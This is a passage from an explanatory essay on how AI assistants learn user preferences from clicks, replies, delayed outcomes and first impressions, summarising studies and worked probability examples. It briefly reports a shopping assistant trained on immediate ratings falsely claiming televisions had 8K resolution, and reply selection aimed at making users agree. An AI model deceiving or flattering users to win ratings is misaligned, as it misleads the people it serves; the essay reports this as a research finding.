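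Copying records show only how often people both liked and copied an answer. A low rate could mean that people disliked the answers or that they seldom copy such things, and telling these apart requires further assumptions. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden probabilities are right. They tested it on copying simulated from explicit ratings, but real users may copy for reasons the simulation left out.

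### When people act on impulse

Several wants can produce the same action, and people also do things that, on reflection, they don't want to do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

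Their argument has four premises:

1. A platform observes what people do, such as how long they stay, but not how much good it does them.
2. People sometimes continue on impulse after the point where, on reflection, they would rather stop.
3. What a person really wants is what they want on reflection.
4. Staying on impulse and staying by considered choice can look the same in the platform's data.

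So a platform can make its users worse off by giving them more of what keeps them there, even if the people running it care only about users' welfare.

Kleinberg and colleagues make this precise with a user who views one item after another. After each item, the user's reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side continues with probability *p* at each step. Each item is worth *v* on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average:

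*length of visit* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*net benefit* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, the average visit lasts 5 items and has a net benefit of 5. The platform then tries two changes separately. One keeps the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.875, and the other makes it harder to put down, raising *p* to 0.75. Both lengthen the average visit to 8 items, so the platform cannot tell them apart by visit length. But the first raises the net benefit to 8, while the second lowers it to 2. If the platform keeps raising *p*, the net benefit reaches zero when the average visit lasts 10 items, and beyond that point the user stops coming.

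One could object to the third premise. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is right, but people can also be too strict with themselves and undervalue an evening of harmless fun. Without this premise, the argument shows only that behaviour reveals one of two conflicting sets of wants.

Engagement can also be a good guide to benefit. In the model, it tracks benefit perfectly when there is no impulsive side and only *q* changes, and it can track it up to a point when the more tempting content is also better. The paper acknowledges this, comparing some content to salad rather than chips. Platforms also have other evidence, such as whether people come back. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return shows that visits are worthwhile on balance, but not by how much, because the user returns whether the benefit is 8 or 2.

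The argument applies less directly to an assistant, since few people ask for code as impulsively as they eat chips. But Mara could want to understand her program and still choose the quick answer every evening. Her assistant should therefore be less sure that her choices show her lasting preferences, though this doubt doesn't justify refusing when she asks for code without an explanation.

### Engagement and stated value on Twitter

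Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far people's behaviour on Twitter (now X) diverges from what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies and reposts. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

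Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with the chronological feed, so for political tweets the evidence from engagement conflicted with people's stated preferences.

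The study compared feeds at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Stated preferences also had drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger fell, but so did the number of tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

Some kinds of engagement match people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. Users' values matched those in posts they reposted fairly well, with average correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.22 for likes, and −0.07 and 0.06 for replies, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet X's published code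 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The correlations come from only 149 people. The study also found a mismatch between the feed and users' values, but it didn't test whether replies caused it.

For an assistant, a long exchange could similarly reflect interest or a user struggling to get a usable answer.

### Learning from the next message

Conversations give richer evidence than clicks because people often reply in words. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. They sorted it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error with a correction, and asking for clarification. The annotators agreed substantially on the labels, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback when labelling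 whole conversations.

Several recent methods turn such messages into training signals. For *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from real chats and used them to train a reward model, a program that scores answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. Their model matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and it improved when the feedback came from more users. Pooling feedback from many users averages out noise and gives a better picture of what people generally want, but it doesn't settle what a particular message from Mara meant.

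*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the content of a reply more directly. Suppose a user objects, "I said YES or NO only". The method calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer, first without the objection and then with it. The model should learn to avoid words that become less probable with the objection. This locates the fault in the answer, but doesn't show whether the user wants one-word answers to other questions.

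*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for persistent memory. It scores the user's next message by keywords. "Redo" counts as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. If the topic changes sharply, the method shrinks the score, because the message may not be about the last answer. The scores adjust two numerical summaries of the user, one that lasts across sessions and one that resets each session. These summaries affect which stored preferences the assistant retrieves, and having both gives the system a rough way to separate the user's lasting traits from their current situation.

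In 3,600 simulated sessions, this assistant completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for one that wrote a summary after each session, a difference that could easily be chance. Its sessions ran out of turns less often (26.4% versus 28.8%), and its users had to write about 7% less. But users with similar preferences ended up with only slightly more similar long-term summaries (a correlation of 0.04), so the system seems to have learned little about lasting tastes from these scores. Real users would probably also be less consistent than simulated ones about when they say "thanks".

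The evidence on whether feedback improves answers is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss much of the benefit. They had models revise earlier answers with and without seeing real complaints about them. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. A judge model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge model chose it in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The exact figures are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real complaint had been resolved.

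Before running these tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which left 47.9% of it. The removed feedback included personal requests, like the one for vegan pasta, that are of little use for training a general model but are exactly the kind of evidence that helps an assistant learn about a user. The assistant still has to work out whether each request concerns the user, the occasion or a guest.

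### How well the signals match what users report

Many studies check their reading of a message against another reader's judgement rather than the user's. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), for example, counted thanks as a sign of satisfaction and had a language model score how satisfied users were. It reports that human reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases, but both could have misread the users in the same way.

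Saito and colleagues used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from a user's next message whether the previous answer had dissatisfied them, which it had in 17.8% of cases. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

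The best systems scored about 33%. If a flag is right one time in three, it has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which makes it real but weak evidence. A small model trained for the task scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the assistant's answer alone, so reading the user's reaction added very little. GPT-5.1, without special training, scored 25.9% from the user's message. When it also saw the answer, its score fell to 19.9%, close to random guessing. In one case, GPT-5.1 mistook a programmer's move to the next function for dissatisfaction.

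Comparing a user's messages with their own earlier ones was more promising. The score of one method, which looks for unusual messages, rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also received the user's previous message. The complaints this comparison helped detect averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that were easy to detect without it. There is too little data to show how well this would work in general, but a curt message may be more informative when it comes from someone who usually writes at length.

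Predicting a person's judgements from their history is also hard. Wu had a model build profiles of 100 Reddit users from their past posts and predict a verdict each had given on someone else's personal dispute. The model was right 61% of the time with the profiles and 58% without them, where chance would give 50%. The three-point difference is too small to show that the profiles helped.

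## Delayed evidence: learning when the outcome comes weeks later

Mara's assistant has given her bare code for two months, and she hasn't complained. What the assistant can infer from her silence depends on whether she would complain if she disliked the bare code, and how long she would normally wait before doing so.

### Delayed, missing and censored feedback

Delayed feedback eventually reaches the system, as when Mara's program breaks in March and she comes back for help with code from January. Missing feedback never arrives, even though something informative happened. For example, Mara might ask a colleague to fix the program and not tell the assistant.

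Feedback is censored when the system knows only a limit on the value it wants. If no response has come five days after an answer, the assistant knows that any response will take longer than five days, but it can't tell whether one will come after six days, after sixty or never. Shops have the same problem measuring demand when they sell out. A baker who sells all 20 loaves knows that at least 20 people wanted one, but not how many others left without one.

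Missing feedback is most misleading when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose some advice helps 60% of users. If 50% of those users answer a follow-up question, but only 20% of the others do, about 79% of the replies will report a benefit. Asking more users won't bring that figure closer to 60%.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 (37.1%) answered the second. To account for the dropout, the researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results accordingly. Such corrections help, but they depend on assumptions about why people left.

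### Counting silence as failure

The simplest way to handle silence is to set a deadline and count everyone who hasn't responded by then as a failure. This biases the learner against anything that works slowly.

Suppose 30% of users who receive code alone eventually report that it served them well, after two days on average. Of those who also receive an explanation, 40% eventually report this, but after 30 days on average, because the explanation helps only when they need to change something.

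| Days since the answer | Success reported: bare code | Success reported: code with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 11% |
| 30 | 30% | 25% |
| 90 | 30% | 38% |

With a ten-day deadline, bare code looks almost three times as good as code with explanations. Including explanations is the better option, but it doesn't look better until about day 42, and by then the assistant may have stopped offering them.

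Leaving out the silent users makes everything appear to work every time, because only the successes remain. Waiting 90 days gives roughly the right answer, but the assistant learns nothing in the meantime.

### How long before silence means no

Online advertisers have this problem because people may buy something up to a month after seeing an advertisement. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed estimating the delay along with the chance of a purchase, so that the lack of a purchase counts for less when the person saw the advertisement recently.

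Let *p* be the probability that a response ever comes. If it does come, assume that its delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. The probability that such a response has not arrived by time *t* is then e^(−λ*t*).

There are two ways to get silence at time *t*. Either no response will ever come, which has probability 1 − *p*, or one is on its way but late, which has probability *p*e^(−λ*t*). Adding these gives:

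*P*(silence after *t*) = 1 − *p* + *p*e^(−λ*t*)

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a response is still to come is the late part divided by the total:

*P*(still to come, given silence) = *p*e^(−λ*t*) / [1 − *p* + *p*e^(−λ*t*)]

With *p* = 0.3 and an average delay of 10 days, this chance falls as follows:

| Days of silence | Chance that a response is still to come |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 21% |
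| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 2% |

The likelihood ratio for "never" over "not yet" is only 1.6 to 1 after five days of silence, but 20 to 1 after thirty days.

The same reasoning corrects estimates of *p*. Suppose 100 people received an answer five days ago and 12 have responded. If the average delay is 10 days, only 39% of the eventual responses should have arrived by now, so the best estimate of *p* is about 30%, rather than the 12% we would get by counting silence as failure.

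That estimate depends heavily on the assumed delay. Twelve responses in five days would fit equally well if 60% of people eventually responded, with an average delay of 22 days. To tell these cases apart, the system needs some older records. It has none for a new user, so it has to borrow the typical delay from other people, as it does with its prior.

The exponential shape is also an assumption. It implies that a response that hasn't arrived is as likely to come tomorrow as it was on the first day. This is plausible for some purchases but wrong for an exam in June, where having no result in May is no evidence at all. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that delays between a click and a purchase range from milliseconds to months, and a single average describes such a range poorly.

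The assistant should wait to see whether Mara returns with a broken program she can't repair. Suppose this happens after 100 days on average if bare code is wrong for her, and never if it suits her. If the assistant starts at even odds, two months without such a visit raise the probability that bare code suits her to 0.65, and a year raises it to 0.97.

Now suppose she would take half of such problems to a colleague instead. Two months of silence then raise the probability only to 0.56, and a year only to 0.66. It can never go above 0.67, however long she stays silent, because the assistant would never hear about half of the bad outcomes.

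### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how much worse a learner does when feedback arrives late. They measured this by regret, which is how much less reward the learner collects than if it had always made the single best choice.

If each option has a fixed chance of success, delay adds a limited amount of regret. The amount depends on how many results the learner is waiting for at once, which is about 30 if it makes one decision a day and each result takes 30 days. Once results start to arrive, the learner catches up, and the early loss matters less over time.

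If outcomes can change arbitrarily, as though an opponent were choosing them, delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret. Joulani and colleagues' method for this case runs several copies of an ordinary learning program. While one copy waits for a result, another makes the next decision. With a 30-day delay there are 31 copies, each learning from a small share of the evidence. If the program's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the limit becomes about 5.6 times as high.

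Mara is somewhere between these cases. If her tastes are stable, late feedback mainly prolongs the initial period of poor answers. If her needs change every few weeks, feedback on January's answers may be out of date when it arrives. Both results also depend on the feedback arriving.

### Spotify's impatient bandits

A learner can avoid some of the wait if parts of the outcome appear early. Spotify used this idea to recommend new podcasts. Nobody knows at first whether people will keep listening to a new show, so the company has to recommend it to some listeners to find out. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options while still discovering how good they are.

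*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) defined success as the number of days a listener played a show in the 59 days after discovering it. The full count takes two months, but another day of data arrives every day. The system learned from 200 older shows how early listening correlates with later listening, and used these patterns to forecast the whole period from a new show's first days, with a measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

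The full method tracks all 59 days. A simplified version with a single early result works like this:

*forecast* = *usual total* + [*C*/(*S* + *N*/*m*)] × (*early result* − *usual early result*)

*C* is the covariance between early results and totals across shows, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. *S* is the variance of early results across shows, *N* is the variance between listeners to the same show, and *m* is the number of listeners so far.

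Suppose people usually play a show on 1 of its first ten days and on 3.5 days in total, with *C* = 0.12, *S* = 0.04 and *N* = 1. A new show averages 1.3 days in its first ten. The forecast of total days rises only to 3.6 if that average comes from 4 listeners, but to 4.2 if it comes from 100.

To choose a show, the system draws one plausible value from its forecast for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. The system can still recommend a show with an uncertain forecast because that show's draws vary widely.

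McDonald and colleagues tested this on records from 200 newer shows, simulating 180 days of recommendations. A learner that waited for complete scores had no scores to learn from for the first 60 days. Another, which used only whether people returned the day after discovering a show, did about as well as Spotify's method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that weren't the best over two months. Spotify's method kept improving, and its results were closer to those of an imaginary learner that saw all 59 days immediately than to those of the other two.

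Early listening was much more informative about shows than about people. For a show's average over a very large number of listeners, eight days explained half of the variation in the total and a month explained 95%. For a single listener, it took about ten days to explain just over half. An assistant learning about Mara faces the single-listener case. It also lacks an advantage Spotify had, because the first ten days of listening count toward the 59-day total, while Mara's reaction to an answer today is not part of whether she can repair her program in March.

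### When a proxy can replace the outcome

A proxy is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. McDonald and colleagues cite work by Prentice and by Athey and colleagues on when using one is legitimate. The central condition is that the action affects the outcome only through the proxy, so once we know the proxy's value, knowing which action the system took should tell us nothing more about the outcome.

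Whether Mara's code runs is a poor proxy by this standard. Suppose people's code runs 90% of the time with or without an explanation, but 60% of those who got an explanation can repair their code later, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The proxy doesn't capture the explanation's effect at all. Whether Mara edits the code herself the following week would probably be a better proxy.

Several proxies together can meet the condition when none does alone. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes work at Pinterest that combines several signals because no single one fully captures long-term value. It also warns that measures from other platforms, such as time spent, don't transfer directly to Pinterest, where saving or downloading an image is more informative.

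A proxy can also stop working once a system is trained to maximise it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small shopping assistant using a simulated judge. The judge rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether a television met the buyer's requirements. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people.

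| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once they knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no difference. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings told a buyer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on simulated outcomes removed the incentive to do this, because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed. But simulating whether someone will be glad in a year that they changed jobs is much harder than simulating whether a television has a certain feature.

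Early measurements can also be too pessimistic. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots over several sessions, people with a personalised chatbot were at first less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary one. Willingness rose in every group. It rose faster among people whose chatbot was personalised from a survey, and they caught up with the people using an ordinary chatbot. There was no clear sign of this among people whose chatbot was personalised from memory.

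### Which answer was responsible?

By the time Mara's program breaks, the assistant may have given her forty answers about it. The cause could be one bad answer, two months without explanations, an update to other software, or an edit by a colleague. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a late result, good or bad, is called the credit-assignment problem.

Much of what happens after advice about a job or an illness has nothing to do with the assistant, since people often find work or recover anyway. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) shows how misleading these outcomes can be. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships, and answered questions again two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed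 the advice, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who hadn't followed it.

An assistant that heard only from these users would probably conclude that its advice worked. But the study also had a comparison group who talked to the chatbot about their hobbies. People in that group who followed its suggestions improved at least as much, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ in average well-being. People who follow advice may simply be more ready to change something in their lives.

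A company can make this kind of comparison by randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant and then seeing which version helps people on average. This doesn't show which of forty answers helped Mara, because the company can't see how she would have done with different ones.

One approach gives each action credit for how much it changed the predicted outcome. If a user's chance of success is 50% before an answer and 70% after it, the answer gets 0.2. If the next answer lowers the chance to 60%, it loses 0.1. If the user then succeeds, the last step gets 0.4, and the credits add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 1. *TRACE* (2026) describes RUDDER, an established method of this type, which moves a late reward back to the decisions that made it predictable. The credits depend on the accuracy of the predictions, and the method can credit a step that was a sign of success but didn't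 cause it.

Persistent memory makes the problem harder, because what an assistant writes down in one session affects every later session. *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards each session in which a system writes memories according to the system's average success on later questions. A session that saved nothing useful therefore shares the credit with one that saved the crucial fact.

Training usually compares several attempts at the same task, but after a few sessions each attempt has different notes, so a good decision in session ten can score badly because of a mistake in session three. To make the comparison fairer, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, restored the memory exactly as it was before a chosen session and ran that session several times, so that differences in the results couldn't come from earlier notes. They also lengthened the training in stages, from 8 sessions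 to 16 and then 32, because early mistakes spread.

Both methods reward a memory for helping to answer questions about past conversations correctly, not for leading to advice that served the user well.

### Training on what users do days later

Some recent work trains an assistant on what its users do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts what users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, will do after each reply, including whether they will come back within a certain number of days.

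In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return alone raised the estimated chance that a user would return by only 0.78 percentage points, because the candidate replies differed little in their predicted effect on whether the user came back days later. Choosing by a mix of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and return, raised it by 1.54 points. Zhu and colleagues then trained Ash on this mix and tested it for three weeks with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 points, and the share who returned a week later rose by 2.60 points.

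The simulations also showed that this could easily go wrong. Choosing replies only to make users agree raised the estimated chance of return by 1.47 points, almost as much as the full mix did, but users wrote shorter messages and revealed less about themselves.

Returning to the app is only a proxy for getting better. Zhu and colleagues chose not to train on a depression questionnaire because it burdens users and many drop out. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more improve more, but this could be partly because people who are improving keep using it. Someone who has recovered may also have no reason to return.

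An assistant could also reason about late consequences without special training, since current models can read their own notes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested this with a simulated wholesale business. Each model bought fruit and vegetables for 90 days, starting every morning with a new conversation and its own notes. If the model failed to deliver everything restaurants had ordered, the restaurants reduced their orders weeks later.

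Across 323 runs with such customers, nine leading models wrote down the connection between the falling orders and their own failed deliveries in only 21.4% of runs. They also protected all the customers within three days of noting it in only 3.7% of runs. These figures somewhat understate the models' competence, because some had protected most customers from the start. But in one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't change its policy until day 71.

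One run of Gemini 4 Argon did much better. It had protected two customers early on. On day 10 it found that they were still ordering as much as before, while the four unprotected customers had cut their orders by about half, so it protected those four that morning. The comparison solved the credit-assignment problem because all six customers faced the same market and differed mainly in how the model had treated them. An assistant could try something similar by explaining some of Mara's programs and not others, and then checking which ones she can maintain. With one user and a few programs, though, the result would be weak evidence.

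### The objection to following people up

The most direct way to learn about late outcomes is to ask. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose sending follow-up questions to users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers first to evaluate assistants and later, if the measures prove sound, to train them.

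One objection to following up with people is that it is intrusive. The company has to remember what someone was worried about and raise it again. A person who asked about a lump or a failing marriage may not want a cheerful question about it three months later. The answers would also be sensitive, and a company with a reason to collect them might collect more than it needs.

Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train assistants on engagement, which also has long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks. They want follow-ups to be voluntary, minimal and designed for privacy. This is a good argument against relying on engagement alone, but it doesn't remove the intrusion. And if follow-ups are voluntary, the people who agree to them probably differ from those who don't, which brings back the problem of missing feedback. Luettgau and colleagues heard back from about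 95% of their participants, but they had recruited them for a study. An ordinary assistant would probably get far fewer replies.

A follow-up is less intrusive if the user decides whether to have one when the assistant gives the advice. The assistant could ask Mara whether she wants it to check in March that she can still maintain the program, and store only that question and its date. For a follow-up about health, it would need her explicit permission, especially if, like Claude, it stores nothing about health by default. If she doesn't answer in March, the assistant should treat this as missing feedback, not as a sign that all is well, and shouldn't ask again.

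## How a wrong first impression locks in

Lock-in occurs when Mara's assistant misjudges her in the first week and doesn't correct itself once better evidence arrives. Its belief about her is locked in if an ideal learner, given the same starting probabilities and the evidence since the first session, would now treat her differently.

The evidence used to judge lock-in has to include anything the assistant's own behaviour prevented it from seeing. Otherwise, an assistant could be judged free of lock-in just because it never did anything that might prove it wrong.

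A well-supported belief can look like a locked-in one because both survive a contrary observation. But the odds of a well-supported belief still fall, while the odds of a locked-in belief stay the same because the assistant has stopped learning. If Mara asks "why does this work?", her question should cut the odds that she is terse by habit to a third, whether those odds rest on ten unhurried requests or on one hurried evening. That should be enough for the assistant to drop the belief only if it rests on the one evening.

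A stale belief is one that was once true of the user but no longer is. AI Engineer's *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (2026) reports a talk by Shlok Khemani, who spent a year reverse engineering the memory of ChatGPT and other assistants. When he gave the talk in San Francisco, ChatGPT's list of memories still included a stale note that he was going to Bengaluru. His profile also recorded travel to Turkey in 2025, but that belief was wrong from the start because he has never been there. Stale beliefs can lock in too, if the assistant keeps them after evidence of a change arrives.

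### Misreading contrary evidence

A learner that misreads some of the evidence against a wrong belief can keep that belief despite receiving plenty of such evidence. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, worked out how much misreading this takes. Their learner chooses between two hypotheses that are equally likely at the start. It receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the truth with probability θ. It correctly reads any signal that supports the hypothesis it currently favours, but with probability *q* it misreads a contrary signal as support. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, unaware that it misreads any signals.

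Suppose Mara likes explanations, her assistant believes she doesn't, and θ = 0.6. Out of 100 signals, about 60 will point to explanations and 40 to bare code. If *q* = 0.25, the assistant misreads 15 of the 60, so it counts 55 signals for its wrong belief and 45 against. Each of the ten extra signals multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An assistant that began only slightly on the wrong side of even odds therefore ends at roughly 60 to 1 in favour of the wrong belief. An unbiased learner would have counted 20 extra signals for the correct belief and ended above 3,000 to 1 in its favour.

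While the learner holds the wrong belief, the probability that the next signal seems to confirm it is (1 − θ) + *q*θ. This exceeds one half, so that the wrong belief tends to strengthen, when

*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ)

With θ = 0.6, the threshold is one sixth. Below it, the learner always escapes eventually. Above it, some learners become certain of the wrong hypothesis and never recover, even with unlimited evidence:

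| Chance of misreading a contrary signal | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time | Signals right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 34% | 13% | 2% |

When evidence is ambiguous, even a small bias can lock in a wrong first impression. If signals are right only 55% of the time, misreading one in ten of those that contradict the learner's current belief is enough. The risk is higher if the learner already leans the wrong way. Rabin and Schrag consider a learner that starts out 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55.1% of the time, and misreads a third of the contrary ones. They calculate that it has a 79% chance of never recovering. Much of the evidence an assistant sees about Mara is roughly this weak.

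The model implies that contrary observations in a biased learner's records deserve extra weight, because the learner recorded them despite its bias. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, the learner misreads 95% of contrary ones, and it has counted four signals for its belief and three against. It will put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of its belief. An observer who knew about the bias would put them at 0.63 to 1, which makes the opposite belief more likely. Such mixed records are rare when the bias is this strong. In general, the learner's favoured hypothesis is still more likely to be right than wrong, though less likely than the learner thinks.

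Rabin and Schrag drew on experiments such as one that Darley and Gross published in 1983, in which 70 students watched a nine-year-old girl playing in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group also watched her answer test questions with mixed success. Seeing this same ambiguous performance more than doubled the gap between the two groups' average estimates of her reading level. Students who hadn't seen the test estimated 4.29 school grades for the "well-off" girl and 3.90 for the "poor" one, while those who had seen it estimated 4.67 and 3.71.

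Guesses based on poor evidence can also make better evidence harder to use. In an experiment by Bruner and Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Over half of those who started with a slight blur identified the pictures, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur, although the pictures became equally sharp for everyone.

The order of the evidence can have a similar effect. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave two groups the same six traits of an imaginary person in opposite orders. Those who heard "intelligent" first and "envious" last formed a better impression than those who heard the reverse. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on financial advice whose results support the idea that people use unclear signals to reinforce what they already believe, which strengthens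 the effect of first impressions.

However, some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Sabourian and Sibert (2008) describe situations in which rational people produce the same outcomes as people with several kinds of confirmation bias. For example, someone who is already fairly sure may ignore new information because examining it isn't worth the effort.

It can be reasonable to use an existing belief to interpret an unclear observation. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks a student's unclear answer partly by what she already thinks of the student. She makes a mistake if she then treats the mark as new evidence that she was right about the student.

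An assistant could make the same mistake when Mara replies "ok" to a block of bare code. If it thinks she is terse by habit, it has some reason to read the "ok" as satisfaction. But if it then counts each "ok" as new evidence that she likes bare code, its belief will keep growing even if she would have written "ok" whether or not she liked it.

Rabin and Schrag's learner also can't correct a wrong first impression by reinterpreting a signal it has already read, whereas people sometimes see old facts differently after learning a new one. Rabin and Schrag knew of no evidence on this in 1999, but later experiments provided some. In 2015 the psychologists Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson told people about a man who had broken into his neighbours' houses. When the participants learned that the houses were on fire and he had gone in to save children, their bad impression of him reversed, even on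 a test of automatic reactions.

Mara could supply such a fact by mentioning that she was finishing a release on her first evening. This would change the meaning of all three requests, but the assistant could use the fact only if it had kept a record of the requests.

### What language models do with early answers

Language models don't necessarily share people's biases, and they seem to accept contrary evidence when it is plain. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether models give in to users too easily, also checks for the opposite fault of keeping a position despite relevant new evidence. The software that judged the conversations never found a case of this, so the researchers had to write their own example, in which a model insists that five families each owe $500 for a lodge after the lodge has cut the price of a flooded room.

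Models do worse when the facts arrive a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for 600 tasks into fragments. In one problem, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over the next few turns that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. Spreading the fragments over several turns lowered the performance of 15 models by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the fragments in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions as fragments explains little of the loss.

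The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. *First Impression Bias* (2020) reports a similar pattern in financial analysts, who seem to give more weight to their earliest and latest experiences than to those in between.

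Newer models still have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. The models got 91.7% right when they received the complete task at once and 55.4% when it arrived over several turns. Code was a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88%. But Claude Sonnet 5 dropped to 58% on code when the user also asked two clarifying questions that didn't change the task.

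Chen and colleagues also had users suggest a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then either accept or reject it. Accuracy fell further, to 49.9% when the user accepted the change and 47.4% when the user rejected it. They then examined the wrong answers on tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion but failed with it. After an accepted change, 31% of these answers contained the old requirement, as we would expect if models cling to what came first. After a rejected change, 60% contained the rejected suggestion, which had come later. The models therefore seem to have trouble tracking which statements still apply, a broader problem than attachment to first impressions.

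Once a model has gone wrong, more conversation often doesn't help. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of requests about the same programs. In 40–73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked before stopped working. This usually first happened in the second or third round, and later rounds rarely fixed it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and three other models became steadily less accurate on arithmetic problems as the user changed the request more often.

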